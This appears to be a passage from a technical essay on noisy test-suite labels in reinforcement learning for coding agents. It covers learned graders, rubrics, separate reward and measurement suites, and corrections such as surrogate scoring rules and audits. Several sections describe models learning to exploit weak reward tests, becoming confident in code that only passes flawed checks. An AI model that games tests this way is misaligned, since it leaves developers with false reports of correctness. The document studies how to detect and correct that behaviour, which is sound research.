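A developer can also replace or supplement the tests with a grader that reads the code.

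| Grader | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned grader | Differences between attempts with the same test result | Bugs that the tests behind its training labels missed | Thousands of labelled attempts, then reading each agent's full record |
| Rubric | Missed causes, unhandled cases and unnecessary edits | Faults that only appear when the code runs | Exploring the repository once per task, then judging each patch |
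| Patch reviewer | Mistakes that stand out beside other patches | Conflicts with code it has not seen | About a second per patch |
| Human reviewer | Unfair tests and unclear requests | Subtle bugs, especially without running the code | Hours of skilled work |

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to estimate the chance that an agent's attempt succeeded. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving scores by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when each was used as a reward for reinforcement learning, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. The version that made training collapse had an AUROC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error. A grader can pick the best attempt by ranking a good one first, but training also depends on its scores for all the other attempts.

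Shum and colleagues reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified by adding the final grader's score to the test result, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The grader had learned from fail-to-pass results, so it may also have learned to approve incorrect code that weak tests accept. If a developer used the grader's score as the label for a model's stated confidence, the model would learn to predict that score rather than whether its code is correct.

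A rubric is a checklist for one task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository and wrote the rubric, and GPT-5 marked each item as met or not. The scores separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.886. When a patch passed the tests but scored poorly, GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, such as a missed cause or an unhandled case. Many of the other 46% required one particular fix, a fault they share with strict tests. Rubric objections can suggest new tests, but they are too unreliable to overturn a label.

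*Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes R4P, a reviewer trained to read an issue and four patches together and identify the correct ones. R4P agreed with the hidden tests on 72.2% of patches and was about 50 times faster than running them. An agent trained only on its verdicts improved by 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, to 26.2%.

R4P is therefore good enough to teach a model to write better code, but its verdicts would make poor labels for confidence. If it were wrong equally often about correct and incorrect patches, *a* and *b* would both be about 0.28. A model would then score best by reporting 72% confidence in code that certainly works and 28% in code that certainly doesn't.

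Human reviewers are more reliable than the other graders at deciding what a vague request reasonably requires. But they are slow and sometimes disagree with each other, so they should probably review only disputed results and a random sample of the rest.

### One suite for reward, another for measurement

Even a carefully repaired suite will still have some faults, and training can reward the model for learning them. The developer can detect this by keeping two suites for some of the tasks. The reward suite supplies the task reward and the labels for stated confidence. The measurement suite has no influence on training, so the developer cannot use it to select tasks or choose which version of the model to keep.

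Someone who has not seen the reward suite or any submissions should write the measurement suite, working from the issue and the repository. The gold patch and several other working patches should all pass its tests. Separate authors can still make the same mistake, as Tao and colleagues note of their own method, so it helps to use a different model or a person.

The developer runs both suites on the same submissions at several points in training. In this invented example, there are 1,000 submissions at each point:

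| Result | Early submissions | Average confidence | Late submissions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both suites | 400 | 80% | 450 | 92% |
| Pass only the reward suite | 50 | 50% | 150 | 90% |
| Pass only the measurement suite | 30 | 60% | 30 | 40% |
| Fail both suites | 520 | 30% | 370 | 20% |

The pass rate rises from 45% to 60% on the reward suite but only from 43% to 48% on the measurement suite, so the gap grows from 2 points to 12.

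The model's average confidence rises from 52% to about 64%. Its calibration seems to be improving when judged by the reward suite's results, with overconfidence falling from 7 points to 3.5, but its overconfidence relative to the measurement suite's results rises from 9 points to 15.5. The model has also become almost as confident in code that passes only the reward suite as in code that passes both. We would expect this pattern if the model is learning to predict whether its code will pass the reward suite.

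A gap between the pass rates on the reward suite and the measurement suite doesn't show which suite is wrong. If the reward suite were perfect but the measurement suite wrongly failed 10% of working code, the gap would grow from 4.5 to 6 points as the true success rate rose from 45% to 60%. Reviewers should check a random sample of the submissions that pass one suite but fail the other, whichever suite they pass. If most of those that pass only the reward suite are broken, that suite is too weak, but if most of them work, the measurement suite is too strict.

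Finding no gap between the two suites is weaker evidence than finding one, because both may miss the same bugs, so reviewers should also check some submissions on which the suites agree.

The measurement suite doesn't have to cover every task. With one submission from each of 400 tasks, the margin of error for the gap in this example would be about 3 to 4 points. When a measurement test exposes a real fault in the reward suite, the developer can copy that test into the reward suite. The model will then be training on it, so the developer should replace it in the measurement suite.

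## Can honest probabilities be learned from labels known to be noisy?

Even a repaired suite gives some wrong labels. A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for the errors by converting the model's stated confidence or by changing the reward it trains on. The correction is exact if the error rates *a* and *b* are the same for every submission, but in practice they rarely are.

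### Converting the stated confidence

A model that trains on noisy labels earns the most by stating c = a + (1 − a − b)p, as shown earlier. Solving for p gives

p = (c − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a stated 27% becomes 10%, and 86.5% becomes 95%. The software that displays the number can make this correction without retraining the model, and the developer can change the rates when better estimates are available.

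Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, prove the same relation for neural network classifiers. They correct either the training objective or the trained network's output. Their output correction only subtracts the error rate, because dividing by 1 − a − b would not change which class is most likely. A developer who wants a probability also has to divide by 1 − a − b.

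The formula can give impossible answers. At these rates, a stated 95% becomes 107% and a stated 10% becomes −14%. Rounding them to 100% and 0% would hide a useful warning, because even code that certainly works should pass only 90% of the time. The developer should look at how often the submissions rated 95% really pass:

- If they pass about 95% of the time, the assumed rates are wrong for these submissions. Either false fails are rarer here than 10%, or the tests pass nearly everything.
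- If they pass only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident even as a forecaster of test results. The developer should first fit its reports to the observed pass rates, for example by Platt scaling, and then convert them.

Errors in the estimated rates also carry over into the corrected probabilities. An error in *a* matters most for code that is unlikely to be correct, and an error in *b* for code that is likely to be correct. If *a* is really 15%, the stated 27% should be corrected to 16% instead of 10%. If *b* is really 5%, the stated 86.5% should be corrected to 89% instead of 95%.

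Conversion changes only the number. If the model also writes "this should work" in its closing report, those words still reflect the noisy labels.

### Correcting the reward

Liu and Chen put the correction into the score, so that the model does best by stating p itself. They call the result a surrogate scoring rule. Take any proper scoring rule S(c, y), which scores a stated confidence against true correctness. The developer can't observe y, so the model receives a payment that depends on z:

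- On a pass: [(1 − a)S(c, 1) − bS(c, 0)] / (1 − a − b)
- On a fail: [(1 − b)S(c, 0) − aS(c, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

The proof averages the payment over the two test outcomes. Incorrect code passes with probability *a* and fails with probability 1 − a, so the coefficients of S(c, 1) are a(1 − a) and −(1 − a)a, which cancel. The coefficients of S(c, 0) sum to (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b, so dividing by 1 − a − b leaves S(c, 0). For correct code, which passes with probability 1 − b, the S(c, 0) terms cancel in the same way and the average is S(c, 1).

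Suppose a model gives its broken code a 10% chance of being correct, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Let S be the negative squared error, −(c − y)², which is the earlier reward without its constant of 1. Then S(c, 1) = −0.81 and S(c, 0) = −0.01, and the noise-corrected reward is about −0.92 on a pass and 0.22 on a fail. Broken code passes 20% of the time, so the average reward is 0.2 × (−0.92) + 0.8 × 0.22, or about −0.01. If the model had stated 95%, the average would have been about −0.90. Both averages are the same as with perfect labels.

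For squared error, the correction gives the same best report as replacing the label z with

(z − a) / (1 − a − b)

A pass then counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29. These values average 1 for correct code and 0 for incorrect code.

The drawback is that the correction makes scores noisier. With perfect labels, the model's 10% would have scored −0.01 every time, but now it scores −0.92 or 0.22, depending on whether the label is wrong. For the same submissions, the correction multiplies the variance of the score by 1/(1 − a − b)², which is about 2 here, 4 when the two rates add up to 0.5, and 100 when they add up to 0.9. The developer needs that many times as many submissions for an equally precise average. When the rates add up to exactly 1, the label contains no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero. Liu and Chen then set the score to zero, whatever the report, and with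 estimated rates they also do this when the sum is close to 1.

The proof is about average payments, so the developer should also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can distort those averages.

Surrogate scores seem to measure real accuracy, at least for human forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used five peer prediction methods, including surrogate scoring, to rate people's forecasts in 14 datasets without looking at the outcomes. Combining only the top-rated forecasters' predictions gave more consistently accurate results than four standard aggregation methods, and all five rating methods worked about equally well. But ranking forecasters is easier than training one, because a model in training can adapt to any flaw in the score.

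### Estimating the rates without trusted labels

Both corrections need *a* and *b*. Liu and Chen can estimate them without knowing any item's true label if three sources label each item and make their errors independently. Suppose 60% of submissions are correct, and three suites each have *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. Each suite passes 62% of submissions, any two both pass 50.2%, and all three pass 44.1%. From those three shares, the developer can work out *a*, *b* and the true success rate if they know whether most submissions are correct.

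The weakest assumption is that the suites err independently. Suites by different authors can miss the same bugs, and code with those bugs then counts as correct in the equations. Running one suite three times is worse because, unless the suite is flaky, all three shares would be 62% and the equations would give the tests an error rate of zero.

### How many submissions should people audit?

A more dependable method is to have people judge a random sample of submissions and count how often the suite was wrong. The table assumes that *a* is about 20%, *b* is 10%, and 40% of submissions are incorrect. The margins are for 95% confidence.

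| Margin of error for *a* | Incorrect submissions needed | Random submissions to audit | What a stated 27% could convert to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 155 | Below 0% to 21% |
| 5 points | 246 | 615 | 3% to 16% |
| 3 points | 683 | 1,708 | 6% to 14% |

An audit of about 600 submissions would therefore give a usable answer. About 369 of them would be correct, enough to estimate *b* to within 3 points. If auditing each submission took two hours, as reviewing each task did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, the audit would take about 1,230 hours, three times as long as that whole review.

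The sample has to include both passes and fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10, the suite wrongly passed 60 and wrongly failed 60. Reviewers who checked only the passes would have to assume that every fail was correct. They would estimate *a* at 13% and *b* at zero, and the pass probability for code that certainly works would convert to 89% instead of 100%.

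The submissions should also come from the current model, because *a* depends on which bugs the model writes. In an earlier example, half of a model's broken submissions had subtle bugs and passed 40% of the time, and the rest never passed, so *a* was 20%. If training removes obvious bugs until 80% of the broken submissions have subtle ones, *a* rises to 32%. A developer who still used 20% would convert the best report for code known to be broken to 17% instead of 0%. The false-pass rate can rise much further. When Egashira and colleagues trained models with a checker that accepted near misses, the checker's false-pass rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500.

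In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) found an easier way to get labelled examples. They set aside a fifth of their training questions and corrupted half of the correct answers, by changing numbers in the maths and planting bugs in the code. They then measured how often a grader accepted the corrupted answers and rejected the correct ones. With 747 answers of each kind, their formula guarantees an estimate of 1 − a − b, where a and b are these two error rates, to within 0.11 with 95% confidence. But this measures how well the grader catches planted bugs, and a hidden suite may catch those easily and still miss the bugs the model writes itself.

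### Using the audited labels directly

Audited labels can also correct confidence without any estimate of *a* or *b*. The simplest way is to fit a curve from the model's stated confidence to the reviewers' verdicts. This corrects the average at each confidence level, but two patches that the model rates at 80% get the same corrected confidence even if only one comes from a badly tested task.

The developer could instead mix audited labels into training and give them more weight. Suppose reviewers audit 600 of 20,000 submissions, and one common bug always passes the hidden tests. Only 3% of the labels are audited, so the best report for code with that bug falls only from 100% to 97%. Lowering it to 50% would require each audited label to count about 32 times as much as an ordinary one. The model might then memorise the audited cases.

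Random audits can remove the bias completely. The developer scores every submission with S(c, z), audits a random share f of them, and adds a correction to the score of each audited submission:

[S(c, y) − S(c, z)] / f

The average score is then S(c, y), whatever pattern the test errors follow, but individual scores are again noisier. If reviewers audit 5% of submissions, a model that gives broken code a 95% chance of being correct, when the tests wrongly pass it, usually scores about 0 but scores −18 when an audit catches the error.

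Live training also produces attempts too quickly for reviewers to keep up. The run by Li and colleagues described earlier produced 64 attempts roughly every 100 seconds. Auditing 5% of them, at two hours each, would require about 230 reviewers working at once. It is more realistic to collect a fixed set of submissions, audit a random part of it, and train the model only to state its confidence in that code.

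### What corrections have done for task rewards

Researchers have also tested the corrected label (z − a)/(1 − a − b) as a task reward. The correction has less effect there, because GRPO already cancels *a*, and dividing every reward by 1 − a − b only makes the updates larger. Standard GRPO cancels this increase too when it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore leave out that division, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been with correct labels.

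In their first experiments, they flipped correct results at random with fixed probabilities, as Rad and colleagues had done, so the assumption of constant error rates held by design. On a set of school maths problems with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a small Qwen model scored 65.9% without the correction, 70.6% with it and 74.3% with perfect rewards. They then used trained reward models as graders and estimated the error rates. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points in maths and by 0.1 to 1.5 in programming. The programming grader, also a reward model, did not run tests. It accepted 53% of incorrect programs and rejected 23% of correct ones.

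Not all of this gain can come from removing label errors, because a small Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps a model generalise. One version corrected the rewards and then divided them by their standard deviation as usual, which should have left training unchanged, yet its accuracy was 72.8%, against 76.5% without the correction. Luck or some detail of the setup can apparently shift these scores by almost four points, which is more than several of the reported gains.

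*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two corrections on maths problems. The "backward" correction removes the bias from the reward, while the "forward" correction reweights the model's updates and needs only *b*. Both did better than uncorrected training, and the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. To estimate *b* during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers the main checker rejected. A developer could recheck failed code in the same way, but rechecking only failed code gives no estimate of *a*. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

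Changing the learning rate cannot fix a confidence report, because the report depends on each error rate separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* shows that, in one of its designs, swapping *a* and *b* barely changes task-reward updates. But for code with an even chance of being correct, swapping error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 changes the best confidence report from 55% to 45%. The gains in these task-reward experiments are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate score would work for self-assessment, which neither team trained.

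### Why one correction fails for two kinds of suite

Suppose half of the training tasks have weak suites that pass 40% of broken code and never fail working code. The other half have strict suites that fail 20% of working code and never pass broken code. If both halves contain the same share of correct code, the overall rates are a = 0.2 for passing broken code and b = 0.1 for failing working code, and a careful audit would find these rates.

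If the model can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the global correction works. Code with a 50% chance of being correct has an average pass rate of 55%, which converts back to 50%. But a model that learns to recognise the weak suites will report something different for each kind:

| Type of suite | True chance that the code is correct | Best report without correction | Best report with the global correction |
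|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 46% | 37% |
| Weak | 50% | 70% | 71% |
| Weak | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Strict | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Strict | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Strict | 90% | 72% | 74% |

For code with a 50% chance of working, the correction makes both reports worse. On tasks with strict suites, the error grows from 10 points to 21. The two errors cancel when averaged, so a developer who looked only at average confidence over all such code would see the correct figure of 50%.

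Using separate rates for the weak and strict suites solves this example. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, the weak suites' 70% converts to 50%, and with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.2, the strict suites' 40% also converts to 50%. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all questions and left finer estimates to future work. The groups could be based on the audits described earlier, for example by separating the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict from the rest. But each group needs its own audit, and estimating *a* to within 5 points in ten groups could take over 6,000 audited submissions.

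Smaller groups don't help if the errors depend on the bug. Suppose a suite has no test on even-length lists, half of the broken median functions fail only on such lists, and the other half always fail the suite. Then *a* is 50% for this task. A model that detects the even-length bug in its code can predict that the code will pass, so it reports 100%. The conversion gives (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), which is still 100%, even though the code is broken.

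Menon and colleagues give the general condition, which is that *a* and *b* must add up to less than 1 in every case. For the even-length bug, *a* is 1, so the condition fails. Code with the bug and code without it pass equally often, so no formula can tell them apart using these labels.

### When the label repeats the model's own mistake

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why labels that match a model's own mistakes are so harmful to a task reward. A wrong label influences training only if the model can generate an answer that satisfies it.

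A self-assessment reward lacks this protection. When correct code fails the faulty Flipt tests, the reward lowers the model's confidence in that code, even if the model never writes the faulty version that would pass.

A global correction makes little difference. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the model still earns the most by reporting 0% for correct code that always fails the tests and 100% for faulty code that always passes them. Zhu and Kang found that algorithms designed to resist noise did not solve this for task rewards either when the labels were truly wrong.

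### Withholding the self-assessment reward

If the developer can neither repair a test suite nor estimate its error rates, the safest choice is to stop scoring confidence on that task. This often sacrifices little information. When the error rates *a* and *b* are both 0.35, about 11 labels provide as much information as one correct label, even if the developer knows both rates exactly.

The developer has to withhold the score for the whole task, including the passes. If the developer ignored only the fails from a strict suite, every remaining label would be a pass, and the model would do best by stating 100%. As with choosing which labels to review, the decision to withhold scores can't depend on the model's confidence or anything else the model controls.

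A reward of zero is the worst possible score under 1 − (c − z)² and the best possible score under −(c − z)². If some attempts at a task were given zero instead of a score while others were scored normally, training would push the model away from the unscored attempts under the first formula and towards them under the second. Leaving every attempt at the task out of the confidence update avoids this.

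A developer can keep the task reward if correct code is still more likely than incorrect code to pass the suite. This is easy with Ma and colleagues' method, which uses separate rewards. A developer who asks the model for two probabilities can also keep scoring its forecast of the test result, since the hidden suite's label for that forecast is always correct.

Enough tasks would probably remain, since the tests matched the issue in about 8,500 tasks in the training data that Liu and colleagues audited. But the excluded tasks would include many vague requests, and a model whose confidence is never scored on those may be badly calibrated on them. Some of the submissions that reviewers audit should therefore come from the excluded tasks. If the model's average confidence in those submissions is 80% and reviewers find that only half of them work, the developer has found overconfidence that would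 not have shown up on the scored tasks.
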